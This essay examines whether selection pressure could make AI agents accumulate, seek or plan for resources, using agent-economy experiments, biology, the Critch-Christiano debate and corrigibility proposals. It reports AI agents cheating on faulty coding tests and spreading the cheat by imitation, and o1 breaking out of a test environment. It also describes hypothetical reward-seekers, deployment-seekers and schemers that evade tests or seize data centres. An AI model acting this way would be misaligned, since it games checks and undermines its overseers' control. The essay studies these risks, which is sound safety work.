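Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the amount of food that sixteen Claude agents needed each turn. They made 11 or 12 trades when they needed 2 units, 29 when they needed 5, and 8 when they needed 7. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure is best for cooperation. But the game in which agents needed 7 units lasted 20 turns rather than 60, because the agents starved. They made 0.40 trades per turn in that game, compared with 0.48 when they needed 5 units, so most of the apparent decline comes from the shorter game. Most settings also had only one run. In a separate version, agents could have offspring that inherited a mixture of their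 parents' attributes, which selection requires, but only three offspring were born.

The third study looked at control over work. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents that spent energy on every day they stayed alive and every call to their model. They earned energy by solving computer security puzzles, but there were only three puzzles a day. In some worlds the agents elected a leader who decided who got the puzzles. In others they held the same election, but the winner had no power and a program handed out the puzzles at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was higher in their worlds.

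Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences, much like making resources useless to test whether agents are reasoning or following a habit. Energy transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1, as one would expect if the agents understood that energy no longer mattered. But they kept contesting elections and trading votes for puzzles. They may have wanted the work for its own sake or competed for it out of habit, and the experiment doesn't show which. Agents in these worlds could die, but nobody replaced them with copies of the survivors, so no behaviour could spread by selection.

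### Cheating that spreads by imitation

A habit can also spread without any agent being replaced. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass this test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Over 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

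When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped, but did not stop the cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected cheat still shows them how.

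Vaid then planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds. If we treat cheating as a variant competing with honest work, its growth advantage was about 0.4 per round, eight times the 0.05 in the earlier examples. Imitation can spread a behaviour before anyone goes bankrupt or an owner makes copies. A habit of requesting unnecessary access might spread as quickly through a shared record showing that such requests succeed, though Vaid tested only cheating on programming problems.

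Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds.

The cheating spread easily from one agent to another but tended not to last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

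## Can selection turn an AI system without goals into one that pursues resources?

The creatures that evolved to forage inland in Bejjani and colleagues' simulated world had no memory, so they could not have planned their trips. Anyone who saw only their tracks might still have said that they went ashore because they wanted food. Arguments about resource-seeking AI often slide in the same way between three claims:

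- Accumulation: the systems in a population come to hold more resources.
- Seeking: the systems behave as if they wanted resources, and change what they do when something gets in the way.
- Planning: the systems represent resources as something to get, and work out how to get them.

Trading bots that reinvest 80% of their profit accumulate money but don't pursue it. If a bank froze one bot's account, the bot would not look for another bank. Instrumental convergence is a claim about planning, in which a system acquires resources because they would help it reach other goals. Selection could in principle produce accumulation, pursuit and planning, but we can infer little about whether it will produce planning from evidence that it has produced accumulation.

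### How far selection has gone in living things

In *Genetic Basis of Growth Adaptation of Escherichia coli after Deletion of pgi*, biologists removed a major metabolic gene from the gut bacterium *E. coli* and let ten cultures evolve on glucose for 50 days. On average, the evolved cells took up glucose 2.6 times as fast as the starting strain and grew 3.6 times as fast, so they grew nearly 40% more per unit of glucose. Much of this was recovery from the damage, since even the evolved strains grew more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*. The cells took up more glucose without searching for it, because it was all around them.

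*E. coli* can also search. As *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains, the bacterium swims straight for about a second, tumbles for a tenth of a second, and sets off again. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises during a run, the cell tumbles less and keeps going the same way. It detects the rise by comparing the present concentration with the level a few seconds ago, which it records by adding chemical tags to its receptors. A bacterium can therefore reach food from many starting points and correct its course on the way. This is seeking, but the cell only stores information about the past few seconds and does not represent the future.

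Resource seeking can spread through a population without increasing the population's total resources, as it does in plants. A tall wheat plant gets more light by shading its neighbours, but a field of tall plants gets no more sunlight than a field of short ones and uses more of it to grow stems. According to *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars*, natural selection favours such "selfish" traits even though they reduce the field's yield, and breeders who selected for yield got shorter plants.

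Plants that share soil might similarly grow more roots than is best for them as a group. *Root tragedy of the commons* points out that they could do this without calculation, by following a foraging rule that ignores their neighbours. An early experiment with soybeans seemed to show that plants overproduce roots when they have neighbours. But *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* reports no such effect once the experimenters had controlled for soil volume and nutrient concentration. The soybeans in the early experiment may simply have been responding to the soil rather than competing with their neighbours.

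Western scrub-jays, which store food, are a better candidate for planning. *Time in mind* describes an experiment in which eight jays learned that one room provided breakfast and another did not. During this time they had only powdered food, so they couldn't practise storing it. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole items of food. Although the birds had already eaten their fill, they stored about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

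Storing food does not by itself show planning, because jays do it even when they never get to recover the food, as *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* notes. The evidence for planning is the difference between the rooms, but the birds may simply have associated one room with hunger. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports another objection, from Suddendorf and Corballis, that jays did not prefer to store the foods they would want more later.

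Bacteria have been under selection for billions of years and have no need to plan, so time alone is not enough to turn a lineage that seeks resources into one that plans.

### When talk of goals is warranted

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) proposed a test based on prediction. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works very well for people and a little for clams, thermostats and apple trees. Dennett excludes a lectern, because treating it as an agent lets us predict nothing we didn't already know. We could suppose that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move.

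Likewise, saying "the bot wants money" doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its 80% setting. But suppose an agent asks its usual supplier for computing power, is refused, tries three other suppliers, and then offers to run at night, when prices are lower. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted computing power could have predicted much of this behavior without knowing how the agent works.

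Predicting a system's behaviour from a goal doesn't show how the system produces that behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks that the bee wants nothing and is acting on hormonal impulses, and that the "goal" is the behaviour's evolutionary function. The paper also describes *Portia* spiders, which scan the ground and then take a detour towards their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider chooses each movement using a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, even though the detour looks planned.

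There may be no sharp boundary between a simple rule and a plan. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat until it can see people shivering, infer from a map that it is probably somewhere cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Its internal states come to represent heat and fuel more and more definitely, but he sees "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, but adds that there are still clear cases on either side, such as the spider.

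### From advising to acting

AI developers could try to keep planning out of their systems by building ones that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed this in 2011, called such a system a "tool". A tool calculates which action would score best by some measure and displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools, which only advise people, will lose out to agents, which act for them. People who ask for directions would rather be driven. Waiting for a human also slows a system down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading system spends on each decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed. In chess contests that allowed computer help, human players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to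 catch blunders. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern thinks agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run its own experiments and stop them once the answer is clear. An agent can behave like a tool by taking no action, so it should do at least as well as one, given enough experience to learn when acting helps. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents.

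A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan for using everything its owner controls, including the tool itself. The best plan may well be to put the tool in charge. The owner could follow this plan because it is good advice, even if the tool has no goals of its own.

These arguments explain why buyers would select systems that act, but not why such systems would pursue resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page by the campaigners behind If Anyone Builds It, goes further and claims that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This persistence is closer to resource seeking than the trading bots' behaviour is, but o1 was trying to finish the test, not accumulate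 resources.

Planning becomes more valuable when conditions change. Suppose a service always rents computing power from the same supplier and makes $10,000 a month. A rival spends $1,000 a month comparing all the suppliers, so it makes $9,000. When the usual supplier closes, the first service earns nothing for four months, until its owners replace it with a variant that uses another supplier. Each closure costs it $40,000, so the rival earns more overall if closures come more often than once every 40 months. If staff can switch the service to another supplier in two weeks, each closure costs only $5,000, and the rival earns more only if closures come more often than once every five months. Human maintenance can therefore take the place of planning by the system.

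Stable conditions can also turn planning back into habit. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes studies in which moderately trained rats changed their behaviour when the reward for it lost value, but heavily trained rats did not.

### Services assembled for each task

Drexler thinks we can have most of the benefits of agents without building one that lasts. His AI Prospects essay describes an arrangement in which some models draft alternative plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further models carry out its steps with limited authority and budgets. Each model applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a role, which Drexler calls "responsive agency". Learning doesn't require a lasting agent either, since many copies of a model can pool their experience in shared updates.

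He also points out that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals. A planning model might propose buying more servers and give excellent reasons. It would then have represented resources as a goal and planned for them, but it would gather none unless somebody adopted the proposal.

Drexler is answering the claim that highly capable AI must turn into dangerous agents, so he only needs to show that safe arrangements of this kind are possible. But buyers might not choose them. These arrangements rely on people to pick the plan, which is the kind of slow step Gwern expects competition to remove, and a company could remove it by letting a model choose.

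Boudry thinks the important difference between animals and AI systems is that an animal's drives are unified. On this view, the animal keeps its drives in every context, and they are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, whereas a programmed goal is a narrow target that applies only in some contexts. A bare language model does sit impassively until someone asks it something, as Boudry says of AI systems in general, but an agent like OpenClaw can keep its own schedule.

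His point about unity is harder to answer. Boudry describes an exchange in which Séb Krier of Google questioned whether AI capabilities must come in a single entity with drives of its own. In reply, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, defended talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". By Dennett's standard, this is the right kind of defence, but it doesn't answer Krier's question. We could usefully describe a model as wanting to pass a test in one conversation and to please a customer in the next, without supposing that it has any goal common to both.

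Okasha's work suggests that we can treat an animal as one agent because its traits mostly evolved to serve the same end, its own survival and reproduction. That description fails when the traits serve different ends. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Its foraging serves the ant but its climbing serves the parasite, so a biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would misunderstand its behavior.

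A service assembled from a dozen models could be similarly divided if a different buyer had selected each model by a different standard. But if one company keeps or drops the whole assembly according to its profit, selection applies the same standard to every part, and the assembly comes closer to behaving like one agent. This can happen even if every model shuts down after each task, because the company's records and settings carry over to the next.

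Boudry accepts that selection in the wild could produce unified drives after millions of rounds. Language models may need fewer, because they learned from text full of people planning to get money and power. Drexler considers such learned patterns easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context. But since the models have already learned to plan, selection only has to favour variants that apply planning to resources more often.

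### Patterns that bring about their own selection

Selection during training could produce planning before anyone sells or copies the system. Redwood Research analyses this possibility with its behavioral selection model, in which many patterns of computation together produce a system's behaviour, and each pattern makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, and developers then decide whether to deploy the result. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads to its own reinforcement or deployment.

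The steps form a chain of causes. An action earns reward, the reward gives the pattern more influence over the deployed system, and that influence has effects on the world. Redwood Research distinguishes three kinds of motivation that could do about equally well under this selection:

- A fitness-seeker wants something on the chain at or just before deployment, such as reward or deployment itself.
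- A schemer wants something that deployment would make possible, such as long-term power, and performs well in training as a means to it.
- A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motives and habits that together happen to earn the reward.

Suppose developers want correct code and reward a coding model for passing tests, but 5% of the tests contain mistakes. Correct code fails those tests, so training favours writing whatever code passes, even when it is wrong. But training can reinforce only what the model tries, so the outcome also depends on whether the model's starting tendencies ever lead it to write code that satisfies a mistaken test.

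Resource gathering can enter this chain during training or after deployment. If the coding model passes more tests when it requests extra computing power, training will strengthen the habit of requesting it. The habit may not extend beyond coding tasks, and training won't reinforce requests that don't improve the score. A schemer that wants long-term power has a reason to gather resources after deployment, even if it never gathered any in training.

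### Systems that want to be selected

Reward-seekers are the best-known fitness-seekers. They pursue a high reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. How dangerous they are depends partly on how long they expect the episode to last. A system that expects its score in an hour has little time to take control, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has much longer.

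A system could also care only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted total of the rewards that follow it. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, and in that case such a system behaves just like a reward-seeker. But Redwood Research thinks it may be less likely to take over, because a takeover would require several actions and the system, when choosing one action, has no direct reason to get the others rewarded.

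The fitness-seeker that matters most for resource gathering is one that aims to be the system deployed to do the work, and it will give up reward if that helps it stay in use. Developers could try to distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they give the system real control over its own training in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it that they have done so. The test should separate the two because a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew that the developers would then refuse to deploy it, while a system that aims to be deployed would leave the reward alone.

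Redwood Research worries that developers who keep training away the visible reward-seekers will end up with systems that are harder to detect. The result depends heavily on whether developers discard or retrain the models that fail a test. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, ten seek reward, one seeks deployment, and the test catches nine of the reward-seekers. If developers discard those nine, two fitness-seekers remain. If they retrain the nine until they pass, and four pass only because they have learned to distrust the test or to care about deployment, six fitness-seekers remain and the test detects none of them.

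A system that seeks deployment may at first want influence only for as long as its deployment lasts, and might even settle for a modest job such as reviewing code. Once its deployment is secure, it can do little more for that short-term aim, so even a weak interest in having influence later could start to guide its choices. It might then try to control the data centre it runs in. Such a system could also begin as a schemer, which seeks deployment as a means to another aim. If training never exercises the reasoning that connects the two, the system may lose the other aim and go on seeking deployment for its own sake.

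Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. It sees signs of reward-seeking in some current models, but its case for deployment-seekers is still theoretical.

### How selection could supply the reasoner

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent whose choices depend on later outcomes, but not how such an agent arises. Selection could produce one, as in Christiano's account of influence-seeking patterns. Buyers choose systems that act, changing conditions favour those that plan, and training strengthens whatever motives earn reward and deployment. The result may be a system that can work out for itself that money, access and computing power would help it stay in use.

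Part of Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals also wouldn't apply to a deployment-seeker. Being shut down would take away what it wanted, so we wouldn't need to show that most rearrangements of its values favour survival. We would need evidence that training produces this goal, and experiments on real systems could answer that question.

Once such a reasoner exists, its behaviour can change much faster than selection alone would allow. A lineage may become better at planning for a hundred generations while its members gather no more resources than their tasks need, because none of them has had a good opportunity. The next version could gather far more as soon as somebody gives it a budget, and nobody could predict this from records of what earlier versions acquired.

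Selection could also eliminate agents that plan after they emerge. Planning uses tokens, and a market that charges for tokens, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built, can favour agents that answer immediately.

### Tests for a move from seeking to planning

Psychologists have two standard tests for whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. One, the devaluation test, makes the outcome less attractive. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes mice that had learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The researchers let them fill up on that flavour for 45 minutes, then counted their presses while the lever delivered nothing, so that the mice couldn't learn anything new. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour.

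*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the other test, in which the experimenter starts giving the reward whether or not the animal presses the lever. An animal that has learned that pressing produces the reward will then press less.

Researchers could adapt both tests to an AI agent that collects computing credits, and add two more based on the detour and the jays' breakfast:

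| Change that the agent is told about | An agent following a fixed rule | An agent that plans for credits |
|---|---|---|
| Credits will be worthless from tonight | Keeps collecting them | Stops, unless it can use them today |
| Credits now arrive without a request | Keeps requesting them | Stops requesting them |
| The usual source closes, and an unfamiliar one opens | Repeats the old request or gives up | Works out how to use the new source |
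| A task next week will need extra credits | Collects the usual amount | Collects more in advance |

This is easier to test in software than in animals, because researchers can keep exact copies of a lineage's ancestors and give them the same tests as its latest members. If the early versions behaved as the middle column describes and the late ones as the right-hand column describes, the lineage would have moved towards planning. The tests should require the agents to act, because a language model can describe a sensible plan that it learned from human writing and then not follow it.

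Failing one test would prove little, because an agent that once planned may have settled into a routine, as the heavily trained rats did. Passing isn't conclusive either. Okasha doubts that any list of behavioural criteria could settle whether an animal has mental representations, because the link between behaviour and representations is too indirect. But if an agent passed all four tests in unfamiliar settings, its behaviour would be much harder to explain by a rule like the spider's.

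Many language models could probably pass some of these tests before any selection, since Zhang and Shang's agents almost stopped transferring energy once it no longer mattered. To show that selection was responsible, researchers would need to keep the underlying model the same throughout and compare the lineage with a neutral one, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

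## How large is the advantage of gathering resources for their own sake?

A system that plans may gather resources for some further purpose, such as improving its owner's life, or only to have more of them. In 2021, Critch and Christiano disagreed about how strongly competition favours systems and firms that only seek more. In the comments on his story of the production web, Critch wrote that entities with no plan for their resources except acquiring more tend to outcompete those with some other ultimate goal, such as people having good relationships with their children.

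Christiano replied that such pure accumulators would win "very, very slowly". He estimated that if he saved 95% while the average saver saved 99%, his share of the economy would roughly halve while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

### Checking the figure

Half is roughly right, but the exact answer depends on what people are saving a percentage of. Suppose they spend only from their investment income and reinvest the rest continuously. At a rate of return r, the economy grows at 0.99r and the 95% saver's wealth at 0.95r. The economy has grown 10,000-fold when 0.99 × r × t = ln 10,000 = 9.21, so r × t = 9.30. Compared with where it started, the saver's share is then

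e^((0.95 − 0.99) × 9.30) = e^(−0.372) = 0.69

The share falls by 31% regardless of the rate of return. A higher return shortens the time the growth takes, from 186 years at 5% a year to 31 years at 30%.

Now suppose that everyone's wealth doubles each period, and that people then spend a percentage of the whole amount. The economy grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per period and the 95% saver's wealth by 1.90. Growing 10,000-fold takes ln 10,000 / ln 1.98 = 13.5 periods, which leaves the saver with

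(1.90 / 1.98)^13.5 = 0.57

This is closer to Christiano's figure. The loss is larger because the saver now spends 5% of the original capital as well as 5% of the income from it. In this version, slower growth also increases the loss, because it means more rounds of spending. If wealth grows by only 10% before each round, the economy needs 108 rounds, and the saver ends with about 1% of the original share.

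| What people spend from | Saver's rate | Average rate | Part of original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, reinvested continuously | 95% | 99% | 69% |
| All wealth, each time it doubles | 95% | 99% | 57% |
| All wealth, each time it grows 10% | 95% | 99% | 1% |
| Income, reinvested continuously | 25% | 100% | 0.1% |

The last row uses Christiano's own comparison between the world's current savings rate, which he put at only 25%, and that of accumulators, who might save nearly everything. So the advantage is tiny only if people who care about other things also learn to save most of what they earn.

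Christiano thinks competing groups could afford to keep people safe and comfortable, because this would cost little compared with the output of a much larger economy. Suppose a group spends a fixed amount on people each year, equal to 2% of its initial wealth, and earns 30% a year on its investments. It can fund this spending forever by setting aside 2/30, or about 7%, of its initial wealth. The rest can grow as fast as the wealth of a group that reinvests everything, so the first group falls about 7% behind the second and no further. If the return were 5%, it would have to set aside 40%.

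The first calculation also gives a general rule. If a group's growth rate is lower than the economy's by a fraction f, then after the economy has grown X-fold the group has X^(−f) of its original share. Over 10,000-fold growth, a group that grows 1% more slowly than the economy loses 9% of its share, one that grows 10% more slowly loses 60%, and one that grows half as fast loses 99%. We can use the same rule to estimate the effect of any other lasting advantage that accumulators might have.

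### Stealing the strategy

Christiano's reply relies on an idea he had named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, explains it with a utilitarian, whose goal is as much happiness as possible, competing against an AI system whose goal is as many paperclips as possible. The utilitarian can fight, trade and expand exactly as the AI system does, and only at the end use the resources for happiness instead of paperclips. If every group can copy its rivals' best strategies, no group is at a disadvantage because of its ultimate goals.

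If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, a whole population can come to gather resources while its members' final values stay as varied as before. Instrumental convergence leads everyone to save and expand whatever their final values, so the covariance between those values and fitness is zero and selection favours none of them. An observer who saw only the behaviour might wrongly conclude that accumulators had replaced everybody else. The trading bots couldn't escape selection this way because strategy-stealing requires planning, and a bot that reinvests 20% can't work out that it should reinvest 80% for now.

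A group that has to keep saving for as long as it has rivals may never get to spend anything. Christiano pointed to a thought experiment that addresses this worry. Two civilisations spread through an otherwise empty universe, one to create happy lives and the other only to spread. The first can travel almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives until there are no more galaxies to reach. The instructions for creating them later take up so little of a probe's memory that they might slow it by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

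With unlimited room, even this delay would eventually decide the race. But the universe's expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the delay matters. Christiano's savers would also reach physical limits before their different saving rates mattered. The 95% saver who spends only from income would fall to 1% of the original share after the economy had grown by a factor of about 3 × 10^49, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. The thought experiment about civilisations assumes that the first one can keep its purpose intact for billions of years without acting on it.

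### Values that can't copy the winner

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is a value system he calls "locust-like", whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy would let its owner reach the next one 1% faster, a locust would do it at once. A paperclip maximiser would hesitate because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, and a utilitarian would hesitate for a similar reason.

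The paperclip maximiser and the utilitarian could agree to slow down, since both lose if they burn everything in a race. Neither could make this agreement with a locust, which likes burning galaxies. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes this problem from ordinary arms races, which leave all sides worse off and could be prevented by better coordination. How much the locusts would gain depends on the physics of space travel and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident some people are that defenders would have it.

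He also lists ways that good values might be a handicap even against rivals that aren't locusts. An agent that won't lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from. One that cares about people has to protect their fragile bodies, which gives its enemies something to threaten. An agent that doesn't mind if its successors want different things doesn't have to spend resources keeping their values stable. One that never stops to reflect may move faster, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

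A ruthless paperclip maximiser would benefit from most of these handicaps as much as a pure accumulator would. They give reason to expect competition to favour unscrupulous or careless systems, which is a different claim from Critch's. Locusts are the clearest case in which wanting resources for their own sake is itself the advantage, because only they lose nothing by wasting what they gather.

### Simple goals and fast decisions

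Accumulating resources may also be an easier goal to give an AI system. Money is easier to measure than human flourishing, so a developer who wants a system to pursue flourishing may need more time and research, and may still end up with a worse product. Christiano thinks human values might lose out mainly because it is difficult to make an AI system do what its owner wants. If developers solve that problem, he expects the remaining disadvantage of human values to be extremely small.

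Critch thinks competition would cause trouble even among systems that mostly do what their owners want. He describes a company run by an automated chief executive, which at first meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions are what the board would want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them. Every board wishes all the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Although the executive follows its instructions throughout, the company gradually drifts away from what the board members value.

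Christiano replied that such an executive is a standard example of a misaligned system, because it keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. A well-aligned executive could act just as quickly and still hand over the profits when shareholders asked for them. On this view, systems that gather resources for their own sake gain an advantage from speed only while supervision is slow and AI systems can't be trusted without it.

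That period could still matter a great deal. Critch accepts that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but places the advantage early on, when several groups are racing to develop powerful AI. If the board's meetings halve a company's growth rate while an unsupervised rival of the same initial size grows eightfold, the supervised company grows only 2.8-fold and ends up about 35% as large as its rival. This is a larger proportional loss than the 95% saver's over 10,000-fold growth.

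### Systems with the same values

Large organisations waste effort because their members want different things. Managers have to monitor workers, departments hide information from each other, and this waste grows faster than the number of people. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that a company staffed by copies of one advanced AI system would avoid almost all of this waste and so could grow much larger. The same would be true of a country that put its whole economy under one such system, and other countries might have to do the same or fall behind.

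Critch used this argument to support his own. He thinks the parts of the economy that maximise production could cooperate better with each other than whole human societies can, because production is a simple goal to bargain over, while human values are hard to express.

But Dai's argument favours any set of shared values. Copies of a system loyal to one person would save just as much on internal disputes if that person wanted to build hospitals. Christiano also doubted that the firms in the production web share values in the relevant sense, since each wants profit for itself. In his example of widget makers in the United States and China, an American firm that gave its discoveries to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would remove the generous firm. Critch answered that highly automated firms negotiate faster and more creatively, and that two monopolies could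 agree to charge each other less if both gained. This is plausible, but firms that served human values could make the same deals if they had equally good negotiators.

### Growth by being copied

Critch's most distinctive argument doesn't depend on accumulators saving more. He imagines two cultures, A and B, that both have advanced AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture forms that puts efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The subculture's fully automated companies make A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to stop the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow.

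Christiano asked why the subculture would beat B, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence is often to invest in companies like the subculture's or to copy them. This makes such companies more common everywhere, even though B still cares about people. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage once copying it had become the best strategy, but asked why that would happen. Critch didn't fully answer, and planned to address the main confusions in a later post.

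Copying can have a large effect even when the difference in growth is small. At a 10% return, saving 99% of returns instead of 95% raises growth by only 0.4 percentage points a year. But if 1% of B's remaining companies adopt the subculture's methods each year and none switch back, half will have switched after 69 years.

Whether this threatens B's values depends on what its companies copy. If they copy only the automation, and B's people still own the profits and can spend them as they like, then B has adopted the subculture's strategy and kept its own aims. Critch fears that companies that copy the methods will also take on the aims, because the parts of a company that grow fastest were selected for speed and simplicity and care less about people than the company did. Indifference to people would then spread as a correlated trait. Studies of firms that adopt each other's AI systems could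 test this by checking whether the owners keep as much control over spending as before.

### Taxes, war and spendthrift heirs

Christiano also pointed out that taxes usually shift far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the difference in saving shifts the other way. In the income version of his example, a tax of just over 4% on the investment income of the 99% savers alone would remove their advantage over the 95% saver. If accumulators saved 100% and others saved 25%, the tax on accumulators would have to be 75%. Taxing everyone's income at the same rate would slow both sides in proportion and leave the outcome after 10,000-fold growth unchanged, unless the government shared out the proceeds.

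Accumulators could respond by moving to places with low taxes. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to make this much easier. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) gives the example of an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at 100%. Robot factories would need no local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters and space. Countries might try to punish tax havens, but a haven that attracted enough capital could soon outgrow all of them combined.

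Automation would also weaken a force that limits accumulation today. More capital normally lowers the returns on capital and raises wages, because an extra hammer adds little when no one is free to use it. This effect would largely disappear once robots could do all the work. Trammell and Patel conclude that persistent high savers would then keep pulling further ahead unless governments taxed the largest fortunes most heavily or required their owners to spend a minimum amount each year.

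War and confiscation can undo a small advantage even faster than taxes. A government that seized 31% of the accumulators' property would erase their whole lead over the 95% saver from 10,000-fold growth. But the accumulators could instead seize property from others, and Christiano thought war between blocs with different savings rates was one of the most obvious ways for this kind of competition to cause harm.

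Another participant in the 2021 discussion expected governments to step in before the production web became lethal. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. If these powers had AI advisers that honestly warned them of extinction, they would have the motive and the means to force a slowdown. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

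In the past, fortunes also tended to break up when their owners died. Patel raised the selection argument again in a June 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, suggesting that evolution among AI systems and the firms that use them would favour those that save and grow. Imas replied that people usually reach a point where more wealth means little to them, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell agreed that many people are like this, but said a few have always wanted to keep accumulating, and that they hadn't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. An AI system managing a trust under fixed instructions could keep reinvesting for as long as the law and its trustees allowed.

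## Why might corrigible, myopic or low-impact systems still add up to resource accumulation?

Safety researchers have proposed several designs for AI systems that would not keep gathering resources, or would stop when told to. A system can be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown, or myopic, meaning it ignores later consequences. Its designers can also penalise it for changing the world too much, or give it a goal it can meet without doing as much as it can. Each design limits what one system does, but a population of such systems may still accumulate a lot of resources.

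Suppose a company runs 100 sales agents. Each is limited to one unit of computing power, shuts down on request, and hands its profit to the company every evening. The company spends the profits on more copies, so the fleet grows by 10% a month. After two years it has about 985 agents (100 × 1.1^24) and uses almost ten times as much computing power as at the start, although no agent has exceeded its cap or refused an order.

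The cap limits each agent's use but not the number of agents. If the fleet kept growing by 10% a month, halving the cap would delay total use from reaching any given level by only about seven months. The company is accumulating resources, and the agents are obeying it. The agents are identical, so there is no selection among them, but there could be selection among companies. If a rival started with the same fleet and paid out all its profits, the first company's share of their combined computing power would rise from half to 91% in two years.

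### Corrigible agents

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. The agent doesn't deceive or manipulate them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves their control even when it builds new systems. The paper studies the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. This agent should shut down when someone presses the button, build only successors that do the same, have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

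One method they examined, utility indifference, makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button:

U = U_N if nobody presses it

U = U_S + f if somebody does

U_N represents the agent's normal goal and U_S rewards shutting down. The correction f is what the agent expects from U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button, minus what it expects from U_S if somebody does. If it expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, f is 8. With f added to the shutdown reward, the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to gather money or backup computers to defend itself against its operators.

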